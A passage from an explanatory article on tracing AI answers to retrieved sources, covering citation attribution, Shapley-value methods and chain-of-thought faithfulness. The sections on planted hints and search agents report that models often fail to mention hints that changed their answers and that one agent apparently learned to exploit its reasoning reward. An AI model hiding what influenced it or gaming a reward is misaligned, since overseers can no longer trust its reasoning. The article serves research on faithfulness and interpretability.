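A single round of ContextCite found only about 40 percent of the original sources in that dataset. Tang and colleagues think this likely reflects the sparse fit, but the structure of the conversations seems to matter more. In another example, an airline's agent promised a customer a full refund through travel insurance. The promise depended on an earlier message, in which the agent combined the customer's health reason with an insurance entry in the booking. One round of attribution gave its highest score to a record of the cancellation, which contained nothing about insurance.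 When Tang and colleagues traced each message back through the earlier ones, still with 64 masks per round, ContextCite found about 84 percent of the dataset's original sources.

Choosing the masks more carefully also helps. In *Context Attribution with Multi-Armed Bandit Optimization*, Pan, Murugesan and colleagues (2025) treat the task as a bandit problem, named after a gambler choosing among slot machines with unknown payouts. Their method estimates each sentence's weight and the uncertainty of that estimate. In each round, it draws a plausible set of weights, keeps the sentences whose drawn weights are positive, measures the probability of the answer and updates its estimates. It therefore uses more of its queries on sentences that seem likely to support the answer.

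Pan and colleagues report that their bandit method takes up to 30 percent fewer queries than existing methods for attributions of similar quality. On HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from several documents, with 40 queries per answer, removing the top-ranked sentence lowered the answer's log-probability by 0.521 for the bandit method, 0.475 for a version of SHAP and 0.429 for ContextCite. On news summaries, the bandit method and SHAP were almost tied. Pan and colleagues warn that their method can settle too early on the wrong sentences, and that SHAP and ContextCite may do better when queries are cheap. The bandit method also needs token probabilities, which some commercial providers don't release.

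### Training a model to cite what influenced it

All these methods score an answer after the model has written it. Chuang, Cohen-Wang and colleagues (2025), in *SelfCite*, use the effects of removal to improve the citations that a model writes itself. For a statement $r$ with cited sentences $E$ from a context $C$, they add two quantities. One is the fall in the statement's log-probability when the cited sentences are removed, which shows whether the model needs them. The other is the change when only the cited sentences remain, which shows whether they are enough. The probability under the full context cancels out, leaving

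$$\text{Reward}(E) = \log P(r \mid E) - \log P(r \mid C \setminus E).$$

With the probabilities in the table, citing A alone earns a reward of $\log(0.50/0.10)$, or 1.61, while citing both sentences earns 4.30. The reward is therefore higher for the complete citation.

For each statement, the model generates ten sets of citations, and the program keeps the set with the highest reward. Chuang and colleagues also trained the model to prefer these improved citations, so that it could write them without the extra computation. Since the improved citations tended to be longer, the model might have learned simply to cite more. To prevent this, the researchers added random nearby sentences to the original citations when those were shorter.

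They started from LongCite-8B, a model already trained to cite sentences in long documents. The training raised its citation F1 score on the LongBench-Cite benchmark from 73.8 to 77.9, and the score reached 79.1 when the program also chose among ten proposals. But GPT-4o assigned these scores by judging whether the cited sentences supported the statements. The result shows that rewarding influence can improve support, probably because a model answering from a long document often needs the sentences that support its answer. It doesn't show how often the new citations identify the sentences that influenced the model. The trained model still writes its citations as ordinary text, so they remain self-reports, though training on measurements of influence has shaped them.

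The reward also barely distinguishes between citations when the model can already answer without the passage. If the model would almost certainly answer "Berlin" either way, every citation earns a reward close to zero.

### No agreed test of influence

A citation is defined as faithful only if the passage "causally affected" the statement, but researchers have no agreed test for this. Wallat and colleagues acknowledge the difficulty, so they offer necessary conditions instead of a sufficient one. Their test assumes that adding irrelevant passages doesn't change how the model arrives at its answer, and they note that checking this would require examining the model's internal states.

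The result can depend on the test. Editing the Berlin passage, for example, may give a different result from removing it. Two duplicate reports each score zero under leave-one-out but well above zero under ContextCite. Researchers also remove text in different ways. Cohen-Wang and colleagues delete it, which moves the text after it earlier in the prompt, whereas Tang and colleagues leave it in place and block the model's attention to it.

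Philosophers also haven't settled whether a reason must cause a belief for the belief to be based on it. *Recent Work On The Basing Relation*, an older survey, called a causal analysis the standard view but found no generally accepted version. Bondy (2017), in *Epistemic basing relation*, still lists several rival accounts. In one, a belief is based on a reason if the person would tend to revise or drop the belief if they lost that reason, which is close to what leave-one-out measures.

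Bondy also discusses cases in which a reason causes a belief that is nevertheless not based on it. Citations can have the same problem. Wallat and colleagues' definition requires a passage to support the answer and influence it, but doesn't require the influence to come from the content that supports the answer. Suppose the passage about Germany's capital makes "Berlin" more likely only because it repeats the name, as the passage about night-life would. The citation still counts as faithful, even though the model didn't use the statement that Berlin is the capital. An experimenter could detect this by substituting a passage that mentions Berlin without calling it the capital. Leave-one-out and ContextCite only remove text, so they would show influence whether it came from that statement or only from the name.

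## The view that Shapley values measure each passage's contribution

When two reports give the same sales figure, leave-one-out scoring assigns each a zero, although the answer depends on having at least one of them. On the shared-credit view, it is a mistake to judge each report separately. Together the reports made the answer more likely, and an explanation should divide that increase between them.

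Lloyd Shapley worked out a rule for such divisions in the early 1950s, for games in which players earn a payoff by cooperating. Shapley (1967), in *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics*, describes a player's value as his "expected marginal worth to a coalition formed at random". For retrieved passages, this means adding them to the prompt one at a time, in random order, and noting how much the payoff rises with each addition. A passage's Shapley value is the average rise in payoff when it is added, taken over all possible orders.

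### Dividing the credit

A payoff function $v$ gives a number for every set $S$ of passages, such as the probability of the original answer when only those passages are in the prompt. With $N$ for the full set of $n$ passages, the Shapley value of passage $i$ is

$$\phi_i(v) = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big].$$

The part in square brackets is what passage $i$ adds to the passages in $S$. The fraction is the share of all $n!$ orders in which exactly those passages come before $i$, since there are $|S|!$ ways to arrange the passages before it and $(n-|S|-1)!$ ways to arrange the ones after it.

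Suppose passages A and B each contain the complete answer. The model gives that answer with probability 0.2 when the prompt contains neither passage and 0.9 when it contains either or both. The passages can be added in only two orders.

| Order | Added by A | Added by B |
|---|---|---|
| A, then B | 0.7 | 0 |
| B, then A | 0 | 0.7 |
| Average | 0.35 | 0.35 |

The two scores add up to 0.7, which is the whole gain from having the passages. Leave-one-out gives both passages zero, because it measures only what each one adds when the other is already there.

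This example is the best argument for Shapley values. *Fair Document Valuation in LLM Summaries via Shapley Values* (Ye and Yoganarasimhan, 2026) adds a worthless third document, C. Leave-one-out gives all three documents zero, whereas Shapley's formula gives only C zero and A and B keep their equal shares.

Leave-one-out can also give too much credit. If the answer needs both passages and its probability stays at 0.2 with only one of them, removing either lowers the probability by 0.7. The scores then add up to 1.4, twice the actual gain. Shapley's formula again gives each passage 0.35, although the situation is very different.

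### Why this rule and no other

Shapley's rule is the only rule for dividing credit that meets four conditions. Patel, Zhou and Fanti (2025) state these conditions for retrieved sources in *MAXSHAPLEY*, a proposal for paying publishers whose pages appear in AI-written search answers.

| Condition | In words | In symbols |
|---|---|---|
| Efficiency | The scores add up to the whole gain | $\sum_i \phi_i(v) = v(N) - v(\emptyset)$ |
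| Symmetry | Two passages that always add the same amount get the same score | If $v(S \cup \{i\}) = v(S \cup \{j\})$ for every $S$ without $i$ and $j$, then $\phi_i(v) = \phi_j(v)$ |
| Null player | A passage that never adds anything gets zero | If $v(S \cup \{i\}) = v(S)$ for every $S$ without $i$, then $\phi_i(v) = 0$ |
| Linearity | If a payoff is the sum of two payoffs, each score is the sum of two scores | $\phi_i(v + w) = \phi_i(v) + \phi_i(w)$ |

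Shapley's own version, as given in the Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Shapley value*, has only three, because it builds the null-player condition into efficiency.

Symmetry and efficiency alone determine the scores of the two duplicates, which must be equal and add up to 0.7. Linearity matters when the passages differ. In the earlier example of the answer "40 million euros", sentence A contains the number and sentence B contains the currency. The answer's probability is 0.012 with neither sentence, 0.50 with A, 0.10 with B and 0.90 with both. A alone adds 0.488 and B alone adds 0.088. Together they add 0.888, which is 0.312 more than the sum of their separate effects.

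Each of these amounts can count as a separate payoff. A gets all of the 0.488, because B adds nothing to it, and B gets all of the 0.088 for the same reason. The 0.312 appears only when both sentences are present, so symmetry splits it equally. By linearity, these shares add up to 0.644 for A and 0.244 for B. Any payoff function is a sum of pieces like these, each of which appears only when every passage in a particular set is present. Some pieces may be negative. The four conditions determine how to divide every piece, so only one rule satisfies them.

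Patel and colleagues note that leave-one-out meets every condition except efficiency, which requires the scores to add up to the total. A search company sharing a fixed sum among publishers clearly needs efficiency, but explaining an answer may not require dividing anything. For example, staff who want to stop an assistant from quoting an old price need to find both pages that contain it, but they don't need scores that add up to the total.

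### From games to models

Several earlier methods had already used Shapley's rule to explain the predictions of machine-learning models. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, placed these and other methods in a common framework, which they called SHAP, for SHapley Additive exPlanations. The players are now a model's input features, such as a loan applicant's income and age, and the payoff is the output one would expect from the model if one knew only some of the features:

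$$v(S) = E[f(z) \mid z_S].$$

Here $f$ is the model and $z_S$ stands for the known features. The payoff is the model's average output when no features are known, and its output for this applicant when all of them are known. The SHAP values divide the difference between these two outputs among the features.

Lundberg and Lee treat an explanation as a simple model of the complicated one. Theirs has the form

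$$g(z') = \phi_0 + \sum_i \phi_i z'_i,$$

where $z'_i$ is 1 if feature $i$ is present and 0 if it is absent. Six earlier methods use the same form, including LIME, which fits a linear formula to a model's outputs around a single input. Lundberg and Lee proved that only Shapley values give such a formula three properties. Local accuracy requires the scores to add up to the model's actual output once $\phi_0$ is included. Missingness requires absent features to score zero. Consistency concerns changes to the model: if a feature comes to add at least as much as before, whatever the other features are, its score must not fall. Without consistency, a developer who compared two versions of a model could see a feature's score drop even though the newer version relied on it more.

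They also tested whether people divide credit in the same way. In one story, a sickness score is 5 if a patient has only a fever or only a cough, 2 if the patient has both, and 0 otherwise. For a patient with both, whichever symptom is counted first adds 5 and the other subtracts 3, so each has an average contribution, or Shapley value, of 1. In another story, three men with scores of 5, 4 and 0 share a prize set by the highest score. Shapley's rule gives them 3, 2 and 0. The participants' answers agreed much better with SHAP than with two rival methods. This suggests that people find the division natural when they know exactly how the output arises. It is weaker evidence about language models, because the reader of a SHAP score doesn't know how the model produces its output.

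Computing exact values takes a payoff for each of the $2^n$ sets of inputs, so Lundberg and Lee proposed an estimate, KernelSHAP. It has three steps:

1. Draw a sample of sets and compute the payoff of each.
2. Give each set of size $s$ the weight $\dfrac{n-1}{\binom{n}{s}\, s\, (n-s)}$.
3. Find the linear formula $g$ with the smallest weighted squared error. Its coefficients are the estimated Shapley values.

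With five inputs, each set of one or four inputs has a weight of 0.2, and each set of two or three has a weight of about 0.07. The fit therefore depends most on what an input adds when almost none or almost all of the others are present. The empty set and the full set have infinite weight, which forces the formula to match both exactly.

In the example of the duplicates, the formula must give 0.2 for no passages and 0.9 for both, so the two coefficients must add up to 0.7. The true payoff for either passage alone is 0.9, and the formula fits these two payoffs best when each coefficient is 0.35. These coefficients are exactly the Shapley values, but with them the formula predicts 0.55 for a single passage, far below the true 0.9. ContextCite's linear fit, by contrast, gives every set of passages equal weight.

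### Three decisions about a generated answer

SHAP applies most easily to a model that takes a fixed set of inputs and returns a number. In *Shapley in Context*, Chen and Guo (2026) apply a version of it to FinBERT, a language model that rates financial text from −1 (negative) to 1 (positive). FinBERT gave about 0.94 to a sentence about a company that reported strong earnings for the quarter, and about −0.04 to a neutral sentence about a company's financial statement for the year. Chen and Guo removed phrases from the first sentence by replacing them with the matching wording from the neutral one. The word "strong" had a Shapley value of 0.95, "earnings" had 0.05 and the phrase about the quarter had −0.02. These values add up to 0.98, the difference between the two sentences' scores.

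Anyone computing Shapley values for a generated answer has to decide what the players are, how to turn the answer into a numerical payoff, and what replaces a removed input. The first two decisions are needed because a prompt has no natural division into features and an answer has no inherent numerical value.

Researchers have applied Shapley values to quite different problems. *TokenSHAP* (Horovicz and Goldshmidt, 2024) scores the pieces of any prompt. *TokenShapley* (Xiao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) traces single words of an answer, such as a name or a year, back to the text the model read. Patel and colleagues, like Ye and Yoganarasimhan, want to pay the people whose writing an answer draws on.

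| Method | Players | Payoff | Effect of removing a player |
|---|---|---|---|
| TokenSHAP, by Horovicz and Goldshmidt | Tokens or phrases of the prompt | Similarity of wording between a new answer and the original | The model answers a prompt without that piece |
| TokenShapley, by Xiao and colleagues | Tokens of the context | 1 if a simple classifier predicts the original token, otherwise 0 | The classifier has one fewer stored example |
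| MaxShapley, by Patel and colleagues | Retrieved sources | A language model's ratings of how well the sources support the answer | The calculation omits that source's ratings |
| Cluster Shapley, by Ye and Yoganarasimhan | Groups of similar documents | A rating of how useful a new summary is | The model writes a summary without those documents |

TokenSHAP measures similarity with TF-IDF, which counts the words that two texts share and gives rare words more weight. TokenSHAP needs only the text of the answers, so it works on commercial models. But "the drug is safe" and "the drug is not safe" share nearly all their words, so a passage that reversed the answer to the doctor's question could get a low score.

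TokenSHAP also departs from Shapley's formula. A token's score is the average similarity over the tested prompts that contain it, minus the average over those that don't. These averages weight every prompt equally, whereas Shapley's formula weights sets by size. In the setting that uses the fewest prompts, TokenSHAP tests only prompts with a single token missing. It then ranks tokens in the same order as leave-one-out, so duplicates again rank last.

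To test TokenSHAP, Horovicz and Goldshmidt inserted random words into prompts. On average, the real words scored 0.033 higher than the inserted ones. Random scoring, which should have shown no difference, gave a gap of 0.017. TokenSHAP did better than chance in this test, but not by much.

TokenShapley computes exact Shapley values, but for a separate classifier rather than the language model. It stores each token in the context with a numerical representation of the words before it. To explain a token of the answer, it finds the stored examples whose preceding words most resemble the question and the answer so far, and predicts the next token by a vote among them. The payoff is 1 if the actual token wins. Shapley values for this kind of classifier are quick to compute exactly, and Xiao and colleagues report accuracy gains of 11 to 23 percent over earlier methods on two benchmarks. However,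 the scores explain only the classifier's prediction, because TokenShapley never reruns the language model to see what it would have written with less context.

A stored token can therefore raise the payoff only if it is identical to the token in the answer. In the example about George Harrison's age, no token in the passage can get a positive score unless "25" appears there, even though the reader needs only the two dates to work out the answer.

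### What a judge's scores measure

MaxShapley starts from a finished answer. A language model acting as judge splits the answer into key points and rates how well each source supports each point. With $s_{ij}$ for the rating of source $i$ on point $j$, and $w_j$ for the importance of that point, the payoff of a set of sources is

$$v(S) = \sum_j w_j \max_{i \in S} s_{ij}.$$

For each point, only the best source in a set counts. If three sources have ratings of 0.9, 0.6 and 0 on a point, the first two both cover the range from 0 to 0.6, so they split it equally and get 0.3 each. The top source alone covers the remaining 0.3, which brings its score to 0.6. The three men in Lundberg and Lee's story divide their prize in the same way. By linearity, a source's total score is the weighted sum of its scores on all the points, so the program doesn't have to evaluate every set of sources.

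Patel and colleagues tested MaxShapley on 100 questions that require combining facts, each with six sources. They compared its top sources with those that two annotators had marked as relevant, and the overlap was 0.88 on a scale from 0 to 1. MaxShapley used 5.4 percent of the tokens that a full Shapley calculation needed. KernelSHAP needed about 15 times as many tokens as MaxShapley for similar quality.

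This calculation doesn't involve the model that wrote the answer. For the question about Germany's capital, the judge would rate the Berlin passage highly, and the passage would get the credit even if the model would have written "Berlin" without it. The payoff with no sources is defined as zero, so no credit can go to what the model already knew. MaxShapley's judge measures support and Shapley's formula divides it among the sources, so as an explanation, the result belongs with the support account. It may still be a reasonable way to pay publishers, whose pages support the answer whether or not the model needed them.

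Ye and Yoganarasimhan also use a judge, but their payoff involves the model's behavior. A language model writes a new summary for each set of documents, and the judge rates its usefulness. A document can therefore get credit for changing what the model writes, but only to the extent that the change makes summaries better. A document that changed the content of the original summary without making it more useful would score close to zero.

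Ye and Yoganarasimhan tested the approach on Amazon reviews of 24 products, with two questions about each product and eight retrieved reviews for each question. Computing exact Shapley values required 255 summaries per question. Cluster Shapley reduces this number by grouping reviews with similar content, treating each group as one player and dividing the group's value equally among its members. They also checked simpler ways to divide the money. An equal split was off by more than 150 percent on average, and a split based on each review's relevance to the question was off by more than 30 percent.

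They argue that Shapley values encourage original writing, because copies of the same information lower each other's value. But a publisher can still earn more by posting copies. In the duplicates example, suppose the publisher of A posts a second copy. Three identical passages now share the 0.7 and get about 0.23 each, so the publisher's total rises from 0.35 to 0.47. The owner of B loses a third of its share, even though B hasn't changed. When these scores are used to explain an answer, a passage's score can therefore fall just because the search system found another copy of it.

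Judges can also be inconsistent. When Patel and colleagues had a judge grade whole answers, it gave average scores of 0.3 and 1.0 to two answers that people would read as equivalent. A Shapley value is calculated from differences between payoffs, so an inconsistency this large could outweigh a passage's effect.

A payoff based on the answering model's own probabilities doesn't need a judge, but its scale still affects the scores. In the example of the 40 million euros, sentence A gets 73 percent of the credit if the payoff is the probability of the answer and 67 percent if it is the logit. The choice of what replaces a removed passage can matter more, such as whether one deletes the Berlin passage or edits it to name Bonn. Shapley's formula divides whichever difference one measures, and the four conditions don't favor any particular scale or replacement.

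### RAG-E, a favorable case

*Quantifying Retriever-Generator Alignment in RAG with Local Explanations* (Randl, Rocchietti and colleagues, 2026) describes RAG-E, a system whose design suits Shapley values well. The players are ten retrieved passages, averaging roughly 50 to 90 words depending on the dataset. As with leave-one-out, the program keeps the original answer fixed and measures how strongly the model still predicts each token of that answer from a smaller set of passages. The scores therefore apply to the answer the reader saw and the model that wrote it. The program doesn't use a judge or generate new answers to compare with the original.

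Ten passages can form 1,024 different sets, and RAG-E tests 100 of them. Its estimator, PMCSHAP, draws the sets in complementary pairs, so a set containing passages 1 to 4, for example, is paired with one containing passages 5 to 10. It then applies KernelSHAP 200 times to smaller samples of the stored results and averages the estimates. This step requires no further runs of the language model.

Randl and colleagues checked the estimator on 200 questions with five passages each, few enough to compute exact Shapley values from all 32 possible sets of passages. PMCSHAP came closer to the exact values than ordinary KernelSHAP did. Using complementary pairs without the averaging gave scores that varied less from run to run but were less accurate.

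A more accurate estimate of the Shapley value does not necessarily explain the model better. Randl and colleagues also tested whether altering high-scoring text affected the output more than altering low-scoring text. All the SHAP methods performed about as well as LIME, which doesn't guarantee Shapley's conditions, and much better than ContextCite. The researchers attribute the gap with ContextCite to scoring each token of the answer separately. The test therefore gives a reason to score tokens separately, but little reason to prefer Shapley values.

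The main experiments used two retrievers, DRAGON and Arctic Embed 2, and three generators, the models that write the answers. The scores were nearly binary, with a few passages scoring high and most of the others clustering around 5 percent of the total credit. Randl and colleagues count a passage as important if it gets more than 15 percent. When they shuffled the passages, the scores depended on content rather than position, though they suggest that this may be because the prompts were short.

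A pattern this simple makes the scores easy to read. It also reduces the advantage of Shapley values over leave-one-out, which will usually find the right passage if only one contains the answer. The percentages can also mislead, because they divide up whatever positive credit there is. If the model could answer without the passages, and all ten together hardly affected its output, one of them could still get most of the credit.

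In RAG-E, Randl and colleagues call it wasted retrieval when the passage the retriever ranked highest is not among the three with the most influence on the answer. This happened for 16.0 to 77.5 percent of questions, depending on the setup. Each cell below gives the percentage with DRAGON and then with Arctic Embed 2.

| Questions | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Gemma 3 12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| PopQA (single facts) | 77.5 / 76.5 | 72.0 / 74.5 | 40.5 / 41.5 |
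| TREC CAsT (conversations) | 40.0 / 34.0 | 32.0 / 35.0 | 47.0 / 45.0 |
| QAMPARI (questions with several answers) | 23.0 / 28.0 | 16.0 / 21.0 | 41.0 / 38.0 |

If influence had nothing to do with the retriever's ranking, the top passage would fall outside the top three of the ten places 70 percent of the time. Llama and Qwen did no better than that on PopQA. Gemma did much better there but did worst on the other two datasets, so no model follows the ranking most closely on every dataset. The choice of retriever made little difference.

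The order of the search results may therefore not show developers which passages shaped the answer. Randl and colleagues also created WARG, a measure of agreement between retriever and generator that compares the retriever's scores for the important passages with its scores for the rest. Answers that contained a correct label were more than twice as likely to have high agreement as low agreement on PopQA, and more than four times as likely on QAMPARI. High agreement doesn't guarantee a correct answer, and easy questions could account for some of the link, since a retriever is more likely to rank the right passage first for them.

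Low agreement doesn't mean the generator made a mistake, either, because a retriever's ranking doesn't measure usefulness. Randl and colleagues found that both retrievers relied heavily on nouns and on words that a passage shared with the question. For a question about the capital of Germany, such a retriever might rank a passage about Germany's capital markets first. A generator that ignored this passage and used the one ranked fifth would add to the count of wasted retrievals, even though it had picked the right source.

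## The view that an explanation must describe the model's reasoning

Suppose a doctor asks how much of a drug a patient with kidney disease should take each day. Passage A gives the usual dose, 100 mg, and passage B recommends 20 percent less for patients with kidney disease. The model answers "80 mg" and cites both passages. The citations are correct because the passages together support the answer. Removing either passage would make the answer much less likely, because it depends on the dose from A and the reduction from B. If its probability is 0.9 with both passages and almost zero otherwise, each passage gets a Shapley value of about 0.45.

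However, the model may have subtracted 20 mg instead of 20 percent. For a usual dose of 100 mg, both calculations give 80 mg. For a usual dose of 40 mg, the right calculation gives 32 mg and the wrong one gives 20 mg. The citations and scores could be the same whichever calculation the model used, so they don't help the doctor decide whether to trust its answer about the next drug.

On the most demanding view, an explanation must describe the model's reasoning. Citations and attribution scores don't meet this standard because they identify the text that mattered but don't describe what the model did with it. Some people who hold this view look for that description in the reasoning the model writes out, while others accept only a description of the computation inside the model.

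### The reasoning a model writes out

Many models write a series of intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. If the doctor reads "100 mg minus 20 mg is 80 mg", she can spot the mistake without access to the model's weights or any training in computer science.

The written steps can also help produce the answer. Once a model has written a chain of thought $z$, the probability of its answer is $P(\text{answer} \mid q, D, z)$. In a long calculation, the model can write down an intermediate result and use it later. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, call chain of thought essential to many advanced capabilities. When a model can't solve a problem without the steps, the steps are a more plausible explanation of its answer than a citation added at the end.

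But the formula shows only that the steps could have influenced the answer. On an easy question, the model may have an answer before it writes the first step. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers examined models' internal activity and found that the models sometimes settled on an answer early but kept writing out reasoning.

*Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) therefore argues that researchers should test whether a chain of thought reflects the information the model relied on before they use it as evidence of reasoning. It also distinguishes this kind of faithfulness from validity. If the model subtracted 20 mg and wrote that it did, its chain of thought is faithful but its reasoning is invalid, and the doctor would especially want to see such a chain.

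### Planting a hint

One way to test faithfulness is to add a hint to the prompt and, when it changes the model's answer, check whether the chain of thought mentions the hint. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, ran this test on 12 reasoning models whose weights are public. The models answered 498 multiple-choice questions on general academic subjects and graduate-level science. Young used six kinds of hint, including an answer suggested by the user and clues in the question's metadata. The hints changed the answer in 10,276 of 41,832 runs.

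Models acknowledged the hint in their chain of thought in anywhere from 39.7 percent of these cases (ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash) to 89.9 percent (DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale). A model's family and training method predicted this rate better than its size did. The rate also varied by type of hint. It was only 35.5 percent for hints that appealed to consistency, and 53.9 percent for hints that appealed to the user's opinion.

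Young also searched for keywords that refer to the hints and found them in about 87.5 percent of the models' thinking text but only 28.6 percent of their final answers, which may be all a user sees. Young suggests that the models recognize the influence of the hints but suppress it in their answers. A simpler possibility is that final answers are short and leave out most of what the thinking text contains.

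These rates depend on how they are measured. When Young applied three automatic classifiers to the same 10,276 cases, the overall rates differed by as much as 12.9 percentage points. For hints about the user's opinion, some classifiers agreed with each other barely more often than chance. A gap of a few points between two models is therefore weak evidence that they differ.

The results may not apply directly to RAG. A planted hint is often something the model isn't supposed to rely on, whereas a RAG prompt usually tells the model to use the passages, so the model might mention them more readily. The test also checks only whether the chain of thought mentions an influence. In the drug example, a model could mention passage B and still misdescribe what it did with the 20 percent figure.

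### Search agents that don't discuss what they found

Zhichao Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Correctness*, studied reasoning that does involve retrieved text. They examined search agents, which write down a thought, send a query to a search engine, read the results and then think again, until they are ready to answer. The researchers checked three points in this process:

- **From thought to search.** Does the query follow from a gap in the agent's knowledge that its preceding thought raised?
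- **From information to thought.** Does the next thought make proper use of the search results?
- **From thought to answer.** Does the agent's last thought support its answer?

A language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, judged the first two. For the last, a program checked whether the answer's words appeared in the agent's final thought. The table gives results for four agents on HotpotQA's multi-document questions. All scores range from 0 to 1.

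| Agent | Correct answers | Thought to search | Information to thought | Thought to answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search-R1 | 0.433 | 0.817 | 0.564 | 0.774 |
| Search-R1, also rewarded for format | 0.436 | 0.827 | 0.236 | 0.122 |
| ReSearch | 0.406 | 0.808 | 0.586 | 0.912 |
| DeSA-7B | 0.424 | 0.256 | 0.160 | 0.485 |

The agents gave about equally many correct answers, but their reasoning differed greatly. Developers had trained all of them with rewards for correct answers, and had also rewarded one version of Search-R1 for following a set format. Zhichao Xu and colleagues read this version's traces (records of its thoughts and searches) and found that it often went from the search results to another query without discussing the documents. It kept searching until it ran out of turns and then had to answer, sometimes after a thought that only repeated what it still needed to find out.

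An agent may have used a document without writing about it, because the document stays in the prompt when the agent answers. Zhichao Xu and colleagues compare texts, so they test whether an agent's thoughts agree with its sources and its answer, not whether the thoughts caused the answer. In effect, they apply the support account's test to each step. Khan and Bhuyan note that an agent can cite the wrong passage even if it describes its search honestly, and the right passage even if it reasons carelessly.

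Zhichao Xu and colleagues also trained an agent, VERITAS-R1, with extra rewards for reasoning that agreed with the search results and the answer:

$$R = R_{\text{correct}} + 0.05\,R_{\text{information to thought}} + 0.02\,R_{\text{thought to answer}}.$$

When the researchers gradually introduced only the first of the two extra rewards, the average score for using search results rose from 0.608 to 0.697 across seven datasets, and the share of correct answers rose slightly, from 0.431 to 0.447. When they applied this reward from the start, the score reached 0.766, but the share of correct answers was only 0.433. They think the agent had learned to exploit the reward. Any training of this kind carries that risk, because a model can learn to write reasoning that satisfies a judge without relying on that reasoning more.

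*Does Faithfulness-Guided Alignment Hurt Accuracy?* (2026) also trains models to write reasoning that is easier to check after retrieval, using tests of its structure and meaning. Such reasoning can contain information that a check of the answer would miss. *CUE-R* (2026) points out that altering a retrieved item can change the chain of thought while leaving the answer just as correct as before. In the drug example, a different passage B might correct the model's calculation without changing its answer of 80 mg.

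### Which steps matter

An experimenter can test whether a written step influenced the answer by replacing the step and letting the model continue. Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, did this for each sentence in a chain of thought. They had the model finish the chain 100 times with the sentence in place and 100 times from just before it, so that the model could write something else there, and compared the two sets of final answers.

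The model often wrote nearly the same sentence again, which is no test of whether the sentence mattered. The researchers therefore counted only the runs in which the new sentence had a different meaning. With $p$ for the distribution of answers when the original sentence stays and $p'$ for the distribution when a different one takes its place, the sentence's importance is

$$\text{importance} = D_{\text{KL}}(p' \,\|\, p) = \sum_a p'(a) \log \frac{p'(a)}{p(a)}.$$

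This quantity, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero if the two distributions are the same and grows as they differ more. Suppose the model answers "80 mg" in 90 percent of runs and "100 mg" in the rest when a sentence about kidney disease is kept. When a different sentence replaces it, the model gives each answer half the time. The importance of the kidney disease sentence is then about 0.51.

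Bogdan and colleagues applied the method to 20 chains of thought, one right and one wrong for each of ten hard mathematics problems. The most influential sentences tended to be those in which the model planned, expressed doubt or went back over earlier work. Calculations mattered less, because an earlier plan had often already determined them. An older method, which interrupts the model after each sentence and makes it answer at once, had ranked calculations highest.

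One problem was to find how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. The model began by planning to count four binary digits for each of the five base-16 digits, which gives 20. The correct answer is 19, because the leading 6 is 110 in binary and needs only three digits. Someone who checked only the arithmetic would miss the error in the plan, because five times four is 20.

These tests have weaknesses similar to those of leave-one-out scoring. *Thought Branches* (2025) reports that models often bring back the idea of a removed sentence later in the chain, so removing it once can make it seem unimportant, much as a duplicate passage hides the effect of the original. The paper proposes measuring a sentence's importance only from runs in which its content never returns. The tests also require many runs. The chains that Bogdan and colleagues studied averaged 144 sentences, so testing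 a single chain takes more than 14,000 runs. Nearly all of their results come from one 14-billion-parameter model solving mathematics problems, so it isn't clear that plans matter as much when a model is reading forty medical studies.

Even if a step passes the test, the model may not have used it as a reader would expect. Replacing the step "take 20 percent off the usual dose" could change the answer because the model had computed the percentage, or because it had taken the number 20 from the sentence and subtracted that.

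### Tracing words back to passages

People who distrust written reasoning look for evidence in the numbers a model computes as it answers. *Model Internals-based Answer Attribution for Trustworthy Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Qi, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) introduced MIRAGE, an early method for RAG designed to produce citations without asking the model for them.

MIRAGE first finds the tokens in an answer that depend on the retrieved passages. For each token, a program compares the model's predictions with and without the passages, using the same divergence as above:

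$$m_i = D_{\text{KL}}\big(P_{\text{with passages}} \,\|\, P_{\text{without passages}}\big).$$

With all other tokens grouped as a single alternative, $m_i$ is about 1.36 if the passages raise the probability of a sales figure from 0.1 to 0.8, and about 0.003 if they raise the probability of "Berlin" from 0.98 to 0.99. One version of MIRAGE keeps only the tokens that score at least one standard deviation above the average for the answer, so it would probably attach a citation to the sales figure but not to "Berlin".

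The program then finds the token that the model would have written without the passages and computes how sensitive the choice between the two tokens is to each token $c_j$ in the passages:

$$a_j = \left\lVert \nabla_{c_j}\big(p(\text{actual token}) - p(\text{alternative token})\big) \right\rVert.$$

The gradient $\nabla_{c_j}$ measures how much the difference in probability would change if the numbers that represent $c_j$ inside the model changed slightly. MIRAGE cites the passages that contain the tokens with the highest values. The formula uses only the size of the gradient, so a word can score high whether it made the actual token more or less likely.

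Qi and colleagues compared MIRAGE with human judgments about answers in five languages. Its best version matched those judgments 86.7 percent of the time. A separate entailment model with 11 billion parameters matched them 84.2 percent of the time with machine translation and 68.0 percent without it. But the annotators judged which passages supported each answer, so this agreement doesn't establish that MIRAGE identified the passages the answering model used.

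The objection about the drug also applies to MIRAGE, because examining the inside of a model doesn't necessarily reveal its reasoning. MIRAGE could link "80" to the words "100 mg" in passage A and "20 percent" in passage B, but the doctor still wouldn't know how the model had combined them.

### Attribution graphs

Researchers at Anthropic developed attribution graphs to show the intermediate steps. A language model's layers contain two main parts. The attention parts move information from one token's position to another, and the parts known as MLPs (multi-layer perceptrons) process information at each position. Single neurons in an MLP are hard to interpret because most respond to several unrelated things. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, describe a way around this:

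1. Train a replacement for the MLPs that produces nearly the same outputs from a large set of "features". Only a few features are active at a time, and many correspond to a concept that people can recognize, such as Texas.
2. Run the original model on a prompt and record its attention patterns. Keep these fixed, and add a correction wherever the replacement's output differs from the original's.
3. Compute how strongly each active feature contributes to each later one. These contributions are the edges of the graph.
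4. Remove the features and edges that contribute little to the model's next word, then group similar features by hand.

For a feature $s$ with activity $a_s$, the edge to a later feature $t$ is

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t},$$

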